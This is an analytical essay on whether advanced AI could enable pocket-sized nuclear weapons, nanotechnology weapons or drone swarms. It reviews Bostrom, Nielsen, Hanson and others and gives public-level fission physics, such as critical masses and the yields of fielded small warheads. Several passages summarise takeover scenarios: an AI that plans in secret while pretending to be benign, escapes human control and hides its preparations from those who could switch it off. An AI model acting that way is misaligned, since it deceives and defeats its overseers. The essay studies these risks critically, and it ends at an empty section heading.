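# Pocket-sized nuclear weapons and nanotechnology as AI-enabled threats: how plausible they are and how strong the case is

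## The claim and where it comes from

Pocket-sized nuclear bombs, self-replicating nanomachines and lethal swarms of insect-sized drones are hypothetical weapons that some writers on catastrophic risk expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to make possible. A weapon of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of people in one use, and the term conventionally covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. So far, nuclear weapons have been built by large state programmes, which other governments can watch and sometimes stop. A weapon that a few people could build in a basement would remove that protection.

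The claim has roughly five premises. First, physics permits weapons of mass destruction far smaller and cheaper than those in today's arsenals. Second, somebody could get the materials and machines to make them. Third, AI could do the missing research in months or years, where human scientists would need decades. Fourth, both the work and the finished weapon could stay hidden. Fifth, whoever had the weapon could use it before anyone else had an adequate defence. All five premises must hold for the same weapon, which is easy to forget when different examples are listed together. For instance, the fact that a drone is easy to hide is not evidence that anyone can build a tiny bomb.

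### Bombs, nanotechnology and superintelligence

A nuclear weapon's yield is the energy it releases, stated as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT. The MOAB, one of the largest conventional bombs in American service, yields about 11 tons and weighs nearly as much. Getting more energy from a chemical explosive always requires more mass. Nuclear reactions release millions of times more energy per kilogram, and the idea of a pocket-sized weapon that could destroy a city depends on that ratio.

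Nuclear weapons get their energy from two kinds of reaction, fission and fusion. Fission splits heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and if enough material is close together, this chain reaction grows instead of dying out. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction is called fissile material, and the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction under given conditions is the critical mass. Using less material does not shrink the explosion proportionally, and below a certain amount there is no nuclear explosion at all.

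Fusion joins light nuclei, usually heavy forms of hydrogen, and needs temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. Hydrogen bombs get that heat from a fission explosion, so they need fissile material. A pure fusion weapon would fuse light nuclei without a fission explosion to start the reaction. Nobody has built one. Governments control nuclear weapons mainly by guarding and counting fissile material, and a bomb that contained none would escape that control.

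"Nanotechnology" has two meanings that popular writing often confuses. The ordinary kind, already a large industry, makes materials and devices with features a few billionths of a metre across, such as computer chips, coatings and drug-carrying particles. The other kind is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, define as building atomically precise structures by guiding the motion of reactive molecules. The eventual goal would be something like a 3D printer for almost any stable arrangement of atoms. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes it to newcomers as an automated factory, with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, a million times smaller and faster than a normal one. No such factory exists. Living cells do something related when they assemble proteins from genetic instructions,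 and MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as proof that at least some kinds of APM are possible. Cells also self-replicate using material from their surroundings, but this does not settle whether a machine could do the same with harder materials.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Much of the literature assumes AI this capable, though some versions of the threat require only an AI that gives very good technical advice.

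### Who would hold the weapon

The claim changes a good deal depending on who would hold the weapons. The first possibility is a small group or an individual, such as a terrorist cell, a cult or an angry chemist. The forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* bases its case on falling prices. Governments once controlled cryptography for its strategic value, but it spread everywhere when the computing power it needed became extremely cheap. The essay argues that capable AI will spread the same way and bring the ability to develop weapons with it ("Proliferation by Default"). The comparison works well for knowledge but less well for objects, since cryptography needs only a computer, while a fission bomb needs fissile material, whose price does not follow the price of chips.

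The best-known treatment of what a lead in AI could give a state is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?* quotes them calling superintelligence the "most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb". Officials often make the same comparison and, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, also look back to the few years when only the United States had the bomb. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the "superweapons" that might give a leading state military dominance: advanced drone swarms, new forms of electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that wrecks electronics), decisive cyber weapons, and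 things nobody has imagined yet. The list doesn't include miniature nuclear bombs. An obvious reason is that a nuclear-armed state already has fissile material and can pay for full-sized warheads, so it would gain little from a cheaper bomb.

An interview summary by Luisa Rodriguez sets out the objection that even a huge lead in AI does not let a state impose its will as long as an adversary can answer with a devastating nuclear strike. AI might help find the adversary's weapons, but a leader would want to be nearly certain that a first strike would work before trying one, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target.

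In the remaining version, the AI itself holds the weapons and acts against people. *AI and Cheap Weapons* also covers this version, in which failure to control superintelligent systems could lead to permanent human disempowerment or extinction. This version depends mostly on concealment, because an AI that begins with no territory or army has to prepare without alarming anyone who could switch it off. A weapon that is small and quick to make is therefore far more useful to it than to a government, but it has no special reason to choose a nuclear one.

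### From Wells to Bostrom

The small-group version of the claim is older than the atomic bomb. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist tells his audience that with the energy of uranium and thorium a man "might carry in his hand" enough to light a city for a year or fight a fleet of battleships. In the war that follows, airmen drop atomic bombs that keep erupting for weeks. The narrator remarks that by then the power to wreck half a city could fit in a handbag, and that any little band of malcontents could use it. Wells had a sound idea of how much energy atoms hold, but he could not have known about critical mass, which limits how small a bomb can be. Physicists worked that out a generation later. One of them, Leo Szilard, had read the novel in 1932, shortly before he conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

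Once atomic bombs existed, the worry shifted from how to carry them to how to find them. On 5 December 1945, at a closed hearing of the Senate's atomic energy committee, Senator Eugene Millikin asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, whether detectors could catch a smuggled atomic bomb. Oppenheimer doubted it. He said that if someone hired him to search the cellars of Washington, his most important tool would be a screwdriver to open the crates, according to the passage printed in Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb*. A snappier version also circulates. *A Fair Foreign Policy Is the Best Defense* (Bird and Sherwin, 2001) dates the exchange to spring 1946 and adds a question about whether three or four men could smuggle the parts of a bomb into New York and destroy the city, to which Oppenheimer replied, "Of course it could be done." The Belfer Center's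 *The Armageddon Test* also gives 1946. Perhaps there were two occasions, but the 1945 account is firmer because it has an exact date, a named senator and a long quotation. In both versions, Oppenheimer was talking about how easily someone could hide a 1940s fission bomb, which was far too big for a pocket, so his remarks don't support the idea that bombs can shrink.

The nanotechnology part of the claim goes back to K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described machines that build with individual molecules and could copy themselves. Drexler saw the danger from the start. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario, which became known as "gray goo", is about an accident at least as much as a weapon, and it did not require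 AI.

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud, considers molecular manufacturing together with "artificial general intelligence", an early use of that phrase, in a race between states. If factories can copy themselves, each generation of copying that a country misses roughly halves its forces relative to its rival's, so every government has a reason to start early and perhaps to strike early. Gubrud foresaw devices as small as tiny insects creeping into an enemy's arsenal to disable it. He also expected nanotechnology to allow many more nuclear weapons. By his count, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he found a swift build-up to millions "easy to imagine" with nanotechnology. He gave little weight to more exotic weapons, such as a germ programmed to kill people with certain DNA. He thought they might be possible,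 but a well-armed enemy would still be there to retaliate: "What is hard is to kill with impunity." This is a good argument about states, but it doesn't apply to a group that expects to die or an AI that has no cities to lose.

The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the fear to a general readership with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then brought the fear into academic work on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Bostrom (2009) wrote that molecular nanotechnology might allow weapons systems that "dwarf" thermonuclear bombs.

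Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made such weapons part of a larger argument. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, an AI might acquire several cognitive "superpowers", abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. One is technology research, which could be used to create military force, among other things. In the scenario, researchers build a first AI that becomes good at improving itself, takes over that work and grows far more capable. It then plans in secret while pretending to be nice, escapes human control if it needs to, and finally acts openly. An advanced weapon would appear at this last stage, developed through research that people did not see or did not understand. The argument requires some decisive weapon to be discoverable, but not any particular one, so it is hard to refute by showing that a given weapon won't work.

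### Bigger arsenals or smaller bombs

MacAskill and Moorhouse give one of the fuller recent lists of what AI-driven research might bring. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that four kinds of destructive technology could come with it. The first is engineered pathogens, which could be deadlier than the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europeans. The second is drone swarms. By their estimate, an insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. The third is "huge arsenals of nuclear weapons". The fourth is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which could produce the other three and perhaps add new weapons, such as non-biological viruses.

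Their nuclear entry is about industrial growth, not miniature bombs. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, and they worry that if robots and AI made the world's industry orders of magnitude larger, arsenals could grow by a similar factor. They think even a full exchange of today's weapons would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, though some climate scientists disagree. They think an exchange of vastly more weapons would be much more likely to cause one. They do mention speed and secrecy, but in the entry on drones.

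They also expect fast progress to make war more likely. A state that saw a rival about to perfect missile defence might strike while its own missiles could still get through, and a leading power might go to war before a challenger overtook it. Neither scenario involves a small or secret weapon. They acknowledge that the same progress could also produce defences, if people build those first.

Very few people have proposed small or cheap nuclear weapons as something AI would enable. The clearest case is *The Future of Nuclear War* by Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk. He fairly objects that forecasters assume AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology will advance by many orders of magnitude, yet still picture nuclear war as the superpower exchange of the last century. He expects very large bombs of many gigatons, a range of exotic special-purpose weapons, and cheaper bombs, including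 hypothetical pure fusion weapons. In his account, advanced nanotechnology would build arsenals quickly, and AI could help with design, manufacture and strategy. Cheap bombs would then reach smaller actors and make anonymous attacks and a "worldwide guerilla" possible.

This evidence is thin, and Turchin acknowledges some of the gaps. He calls it reasonable to suppose that exponential growth in AI and nanotechnology will carry over to nuclear technology, but adds that such growth is visible so far only in civilian applications, such as the number of approaches to fusion power. To the objection that the Cold War exhausted the field, he replies that secrecy hides what is possible and that funding fell after the Cold War. That is true, but it leaves open whether there is anything left to find. He largely concedes the point about small bombs, writing that conventional explosives can replace them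 in most cases and that there is "not much need in them". His introduction raises two further objections without answering them. Biological weapons might be a cheaper means of mass killing, and if powerful AI arrives very soon, there may be no time to develop new nuclear weapons. The second objection is a problem for the claim that AI will cause the new bombs to be developed, unless AI can also shorten the building and testing.

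Others have mentioned the possibility without championing it. *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* (2023), by Michael Aird and Will Aldred, rates a long list of developments by how much each would matter if it happened and how likely it was in the coming decade or decades. Pure fusion bombs are rated medium in importance and medium to low in likelihood. AI-assisted production and design of nuclear weapons is rated somewhat higher in importance and the same in likelihood, while atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is rated high in importance and low in likelihood. Aird and Aldred describe the work as a "shallow exploration" with rough guesses, so the ratings show little more than that informed people have considered these ideas. They also removed some material because publishing it might be dangerous. If others do the same, the published record understates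 how many people take small or cheap bombs seriously, but their unpublished arguments can't be checked.

The best-known cheap nuclear bomb in this literature comes from Bostrom's "easy nukes," a thought experiment about luck. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from common materials, but he does not suggest that AI will find a way to do this.

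## The argument for easily made weapons of mass destruction

### Easy nukes

The story of easy nukes, from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), begins with real events. On 12 September 1933, Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if something easy had worked instead, such as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

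In this imagined history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret. He can ask other physicists to stop publishing, as the real Szilard did, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. If he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the government has to close university departments without giving a reason. The students and professors who are forced out try to guess the reason, and some guess right. Others leak the secret, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

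The government could try to control the materials instead. Civilisation needs metal, but a state might ban glass and confiscate batteries, at least after a few cities had been destroyed. By then many people would have hidden some of these materials. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens to destroy many cities. In the outcome he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, and anyone who keeps forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic outcome, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns if civilisation recovers.

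### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom uses the story to introduce a general claim. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites a forerunner of the idea in a speech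 that Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things almost everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

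Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" uses easily made nuclear weapons as its model of a Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now, the few people willing to destroy civilisation would very probably devastate it. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it needs to be to qualify. If an unskilled person could make a portable hydrogen bomb at home in an afternoon, the world would certainly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, it might not be, because most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making a disease that killed billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation.

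The argument estimates the expected number of attacks by multiplying the number of people who could make the weapon by the fraction who would want to use it and by their chance of success. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. His scenario requires only a few hundred of them to destroy a city each, and they don't have to coordinate.

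Similar arithmetic explains why Bostrom expects little from efforts to improve people's motives. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose the number lies within a range spanning three to six orders of magnitude, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the residual, the group of people willing to carry out such an attack, reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That removes 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, about what he suggests.

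Bostrom therefore looks to much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output. He offers the hypothesis as a reason to want such powers, to be weighed against other reasons, and does not say that anyone should build this system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

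### Was it luck?

Bostrom concludes that "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." This is true only in the sense that nobody knew in 1933, when Szilard went for his walk, how hard a bomb would be to make. The laws of physics were already fixed, and a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were never going to cause a nuclear explosion. But physicists went ahead without knowing that, and if there had been an easy method, they would have found it. Nothing in the way science works would have prevented this. The thought experiment supports that point, but it is not evidence that an easy weapon of any kind exists, because Bostrom made up the only one in it.

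The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the real atomic bomb would have seemed just as silly as the glass-and-metal bomb to anyone who didn't know the physics. Two lumps of inert metal, each light enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when they come together fast enough. Believing this requires a good deal of knowledge about relativity, particle physics and branching processes, which nobody had a few decades earlier. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and was an expert in chemical explosives. He still said, "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would "never go off".

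Nielsen also calculates that electricity with the energy of a kiloton of TNT would cost only around $50,000 at wholesale prices. Energy therefore contributes little to the high cost of nuclear weapons, and the real obstacle is fissile material.

A more serious argument that the world is safe is that somebody would have stumbled on a trivial method by now if one existed. Nielsen thinks this is partly right. But matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of accidents have tried only a tiny fraction of them, and people who understand the physics don't search at random. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would think it ridiculous to suggest that the ground could burn. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a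 hot spark, and the fire spreads across the planet.

This is a good reply to complacency, but it also weakens the case for easy nukes. People have combined glass, metal and electricity countless times, so accidents are a fairly good guide to what those materials can do. The undiscovered dangers are more likely to involve arrangements that nobody reaches by accident, and these will often need unusual skill or equipment. There is no reason to assume that most hard-to-find recipes would be easy to follow, though some could be, as on the magnesium planet.

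### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Many people in technology were then claiming that small groups and individuals could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes and computers. Hanson was sceptical, and had never seen a data series showing such a trend. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises extremely steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

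The best reply is that a flat trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because the trend in explosives before 1945 showed no sign of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their power per kilogram, which had risen very slowly since gunpowder. At the earlier rate of progress, the jump to the Nagasaki bomb would have taken about 7,000 years. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that there was no energy source between chemical and nuclear reactions.

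The same research also partly supports Hanson, because power per dollar did not clearly improve. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The early plutonium bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent once the factories existed, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak. But a small group cares more about money and manpower than about power per kilogram, and nuclear weapons, the clearest example of a sudden jump in destructive power, were available only to the few governments that could afford them.

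Hanson's other objections are about policy. He worries that unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law. For every such scenario that calls for stronger government, someone can imagine another in which strong government causes the catastrophe, and nobody knows how to weigh the two. Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and global governance because they are already well known. Hanson replies that people should look for new dangers there too, with as much imagination as Bostrom applies to technology. He also thinks existing institutions respond especially badly to extreme scenarios, and gives the early fears about nanotechnology as an example. These objections barely weaken the hypothesis, which could be true even if every policy based on it were foolish. They are much stronger against arguing directly from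 easily made nuclear weapons to making everyone wear a surveillance camera.

### Adding AI to the argument

Bostrom's paper mentions AI mainly as a tool of surveillance, but Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, connects it to the weapons themselves. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, easily made technologies that could end humanity or kill most people. He thinks superintelligence could quickly find recipes that people might take centuries to discover, or might never discover. He accepts the sceptic's point that this worry is about scientific ingenuity rather than AI as such, and he treats an AI that escapes human control as one special case of it.

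In a later talk, *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. He also argues that defences are likely to lag, because AI research could produce new threats faster than institutions can usually put society-wide defences in place. He thinks it "very likely" that superintelligence would find recipes for ruin, but admits that such intuitions depend heavily on a person's background and that a few examples rarely change them. His judgement may be right, but it is a guess about what nature allows, which nobody has a way to measure.

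Nielsen's argument is mostly about fast research, which is only one of the five premises. AI can't change what physics permits. Nor can it create more of a rare material by understanding it better, although it might find a substitute or a cheaper way to produce it. A finished weapon can be much easier to hide than the work of making it. Oppenheimer's crates could have hidden a finished bomb, but not the factories that produced its plutonium. The last premise requires both that somebody is willing to use the weapon and that everyone else fails to stop them.

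The three versions of the threat need these premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Small group | State | AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | The weapon must be cheap and simple | It can be large and expensive | Any decisive weapon will do |
| Obtainable means | From ordinary suppliers, without an industry | Mostly in place already | Through people, purchases or machines it controls |
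| Fast research | Somebody has to do it, but not the group itself | Must finish before rivals catch up | Must finish before people shut the AI down |
| Concealment | From police and intelligence services | Helpful until the weapon is ready | From nearly everyone, from the start |
| Use without adequate defence | One willing group may be enough | Must prevent retaliation | Must prevent people from fighting back |

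The threat depends on all five premises if the attacker is a small group or an AI acting for itself, although a small group could wait for somebody else's research to leak. A state doesn't need the weapon to be cheap, and perhaps doesn't need much secrecy. Bostrom classes the state's version separately as Type-2a, for technology that gives powerful actors an incentive to cause mass destruction. In his example, missile submarines become easy to track, so each side could win by striking first and fears that the other will. None of the weapons in this example is small or cheap.

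The best-supported part of the argument is that some small groups would be willing to use such a weapon. By the mid-1990s the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated and some trained scientists. Nielsen recounts that its leaders at first only predicted the apocalypse, but began trying to bring it about after failing in politics in 1990. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. A few such people clearly exist, and the lack of a good enough weapon has held them back.

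### Fission in 1933 and 1945

Fission went from an idea to a weapon used in war in about twelve years, so its history is a fair test of the five premises, with human scientists in place of AI.

A nuclear bomb was physically possible in 1933, but nobody knew it. Szilard had thought of a chain reaction but knew of no element that could sustain one, and nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Uranium ore was available, but nobody had separated enough fissile uranium for a bomb or made any plutonium. Research was slow, partly because hardly anyone was doing it. According to the historian Spencer Weart, Szilard was the only person who concentrated on nuclear energy and secrecy in the five years before fission was discovered.

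Concealment was easy because there was almost nothing to conceal. Szilard patented the chain reaction in secret in 1934. *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, finds it unclear whether he wanted to keep the technology secret or to interest the military. The patent achieved neither, though his later efforts to persuade physicists to withhold sensitive results were more successful. There was no defence against nuclear weapons in 1933, but the weapons did not exist yet.

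By August 1945, all five premises held for the United States, with some qualifications. The Trinity test had shown that the bomb worked. The government had obtained the means by spending about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, 90 per cent of it on factories and fissile material. The research was fast and took less than seven years from the discovery of fission. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that only a few years earlier, even physicists had generally thought such weapons impossible. Once governments took the idea seriously, they were ready to spend a significant share of national income on it. The project stayed hidden from the public and from the enemy, but not from Soviet spies. Bostrom thinks that even without the spies, the Soviet Union would have had its own bomb within another year or two. American aircraft then destroyed two cities, and Japan could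 neither stop them nor retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A small group in 1945 still lacked the means to build a nuclear bomb and could not have hidden the factories, even after learning that a bomb was possible. A weapon can meet every premise of the argument for one holder and remain impossible for another, even when both know the same physics.

The history of fission gives reason both not to dismiss vivid scenarios and not to trust them. In 1933, Rutherford was wrong about what physics permits. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi's first response to Szilard's worry was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, which Rabi did not consider remote. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange as part of the case about AI.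 But anyone who had believed H. G. Wells about atomic bombs in handbags would also have been wrong.

### A recent version of the case

*AI and Cheap Weapons* (Felix Choussat, 2025) is one of the more explicit recent statements of the case. It describes three ways AI could contribute to mass destruction: it could help people make existing weapons, design new ones, or act as a superintelligent attacker itself.

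Choussat divides existing weapons into those that are expensive because they need expertise and those that are expensive because they need materials and industry. Because AI can supply expertise, he worries most about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which he thinks even human-level assistance could put within reach of non-state groups. By contrast, he argues that a group seeking nuclear weapons would still face the "irreducible physical costs" of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, even with free expert advice.

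His new weapons include swarms of autonomous drones and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise them, and scientists who once hoped to make them now argue that nobody should. He also mentions more distant possibilities, antimatter bombs and neutrino beams that could disable warheads from the other side of the planet, but treats both as speculation about what a superintelligence might manage. None of his lists includes miniature nuclear bombs.

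Choussat's main evidence is again Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed far fewer people than it might have. He blames poor technical understanding, and thinks better advice would have made the weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". That seems right for the biological programme but is less clear for the nerve gas, because he notes in a footnote that the cult had earlier made a much purer product. Its leaders destroyed the plant after a spill, fearing that the police would notice, and the attack used a batch made in a hurry at a backup laboratory. If so, the cult had already solved much of the chemistry, and its problem was concealment. Advice from an AI might have prevented the spill, but it would not have made a chemical plant easy to hide.

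Choussat wants governments to test models for dangerous abilities, control exports and tighten security at AI companies before superintelligence arrives, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. These measures are a reasonable response to weapons that mostly require knowledge. They matter much less for nuclear weapons, unless AI could greatly reduce the fissile material a bomb needs, make that material much easier to produce, or remove the need for it.

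## How small a fission weapon can be

### Why there is a minimum

How much fissile material a bomb needs depends on what happens to its neutrons. A nucleus of uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium, releases an average of about 2.4 neutrons when it splits. Some of these split other nuclei, some are absorbed without splitting a nucleus, and the rest escape through the surface. The reaction keeps going only if each fission causes at least one more on average, so at least 41 per cent of the neutrons have to split another nucleus.

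The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Small differences in *k* compound with each generation. After a hundred generations, 100,000 neutrons dwindle to about three if *k* is 0.9, while each original neutron becomes nearly 14,000 if *k* is 1.1.

Size affects *k* because fission produces neutrons throughout the metal, but they escape only through its surface. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. A fast neutron travels a few centimetres between collisions, and most collisions just deflect it. In a pea-sized piece of plutonium, most neutrons leave without hitting a nucleus. Half of a critical sphere therefore loses so many neutrons that every chain reaction in it dies out.

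The critical mass of a bare metal sphere at normal density is about 52 kg for uranium-235 and about 10 kg for plutonium-239, the form of plutonium used in weapons. Published values vary slightly with the purity and density of the metal. Plutonium needs less because its nuclei split more readily and release more neutrons when they do. At plutonium's density of nearly 20 grams per cubic centimetre, the 10 kg sphere would be about 10 cm across, compared with about 17 cm for the uranium sphere.

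A 10 cm sphere would just about fit in a large coat pocket, although it would weigh as much as a full bucket of water. It would not be a weapon, because a mass that is exactly critical only keeps a reaction steady. An explosion needs *k* to be well above 1, and the metal must stay together long enough for the reaction to grow. Laboratory workers have accidentally created critical masses, and the radiation has killed people nearby, but the material heated up and expanded before anything like a nuclear explosion could happen. Engineering can reduce the amount of fissile material below the bare-sphere figures, but the parts required add their own bulk.

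### Energy is not the obstacle

A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms. Each fission releases about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ joules immediately and slightly more later, as the fragments decay. If every atom split, the immediate release would be about 7.4 × 10¹³ joules. A kiloton of TNT is 4.184 × 10¹² joules, so the yield would be between 17 and 18 kilotons, a little more than the Hiroshima bomb's. A kilogram of plutonium would yield nearly the same and would form a cube less than 4 cm on each side.

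Wells was therefore realistic about how much energy a handful of material could hold, but a kilogram of bare plutonium is far below the critical mass and would not explode. Even in a working bomb, most of the material never splits, because the metal becomes so hot that it blows itself apart, the neutrons escape through the gaps, and the reaction stops. The Hiroshima bomb carried many times more uranium than the roughly 850 grams that split.

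### The lightest weapons ever fielded

Armies have wanted and funded small nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, American strategy relied on massive retaliation, which left the president few options between losing a conventional war and starting a full nuclear one. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *For 25 Years, U.S. Special Forces Carried Miniature Nukes on Their Backs*, portable bombs were supposed to fill that gap.

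The best known was the Davy Crockett, a gun with a crew of five that fired a nuclear projectile a few kilometres. Its warhead, the W54, weighed 51 pounds (23 kg). Brookings' *The Davy Crockett* calls it the smallest and lightest fission bomb the United States ever deployed. According to *Are Suitcase Nukes on the Loose?* (Parrish 1997), the whole projectile was 65 cm long and up to 28 cm across, and two tests in July 1962 yielded 22 and 18 tons. By the arithmetic above, each test split only about a gram of fissile material, but the chain reaction could not have happened without the rest.

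Twenty tons is a tiny yield for a nuclear weapon but a large one for something one soldier could lift. The MOAB has about half that yield and weighs hundreds of times as much. Brookings puts even 10 tons at two to four times the power of the truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. A 15-ton explosion has a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast reaches about a tenth as far and covers about a hundredth of the area. Nuclear radiation would kill people beyond the reach of the worst blast, which makes the weapon deadlier than its yield suggests, but it would not destroy a city.

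A heavier version of the same warhead went into the Special Atomic Demolition Munition (SADM), a nuclear charge for blowing up bridges, tunnels and similar targets behind enemy lines. It weighed about 58.6 pounds (27 kg), was roughly 46 cm long and 30 cm across, and yielded up to about a kiloton. Commandos trained to carry it in a backpack, while the charge it replaced had needed four men, each carrying a 40-pound section. The US military kept SADMs in Europe, South Korea, Guam and the United States from 1964 to 1989, and Parrish puts the number at about 300.

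The SADM is the best evidence that a portable weapon of mass destruction is possible, because a one-kiloton explosion in a crowded city centre could kill a great many people. But it filled a backpack and weighed more than most airlines allow for a checked bag. The 51-pound W54 in the Davy Crockett was slightly lighter but had less than half the yield.

Other designs were narrower but no lighter. The W48 was a nuclear shell for an ordinary 155 mm artillery gun. Brookings' *W48 155-Millimeter Nuclear Artillery Shell* gives its yield as 20 to 40 tons and estimates that the United States made 1,000. The Soviet nuclear shell for 152 mm guns was about 15 cm across and 50 cm long. One Russian expert thought this was the smallest size Soviet designers achieved, since the navy's 130 mm guns never got a nuclear shell.

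The two rival programmes, both with enormous budgets, probably got similar results partly because they ran into the same limit. But both also had to fit their shells to existing guns, and Soviet designers often copied American weapons, so the two results are not really independent.

### Lebed's missing suitcases

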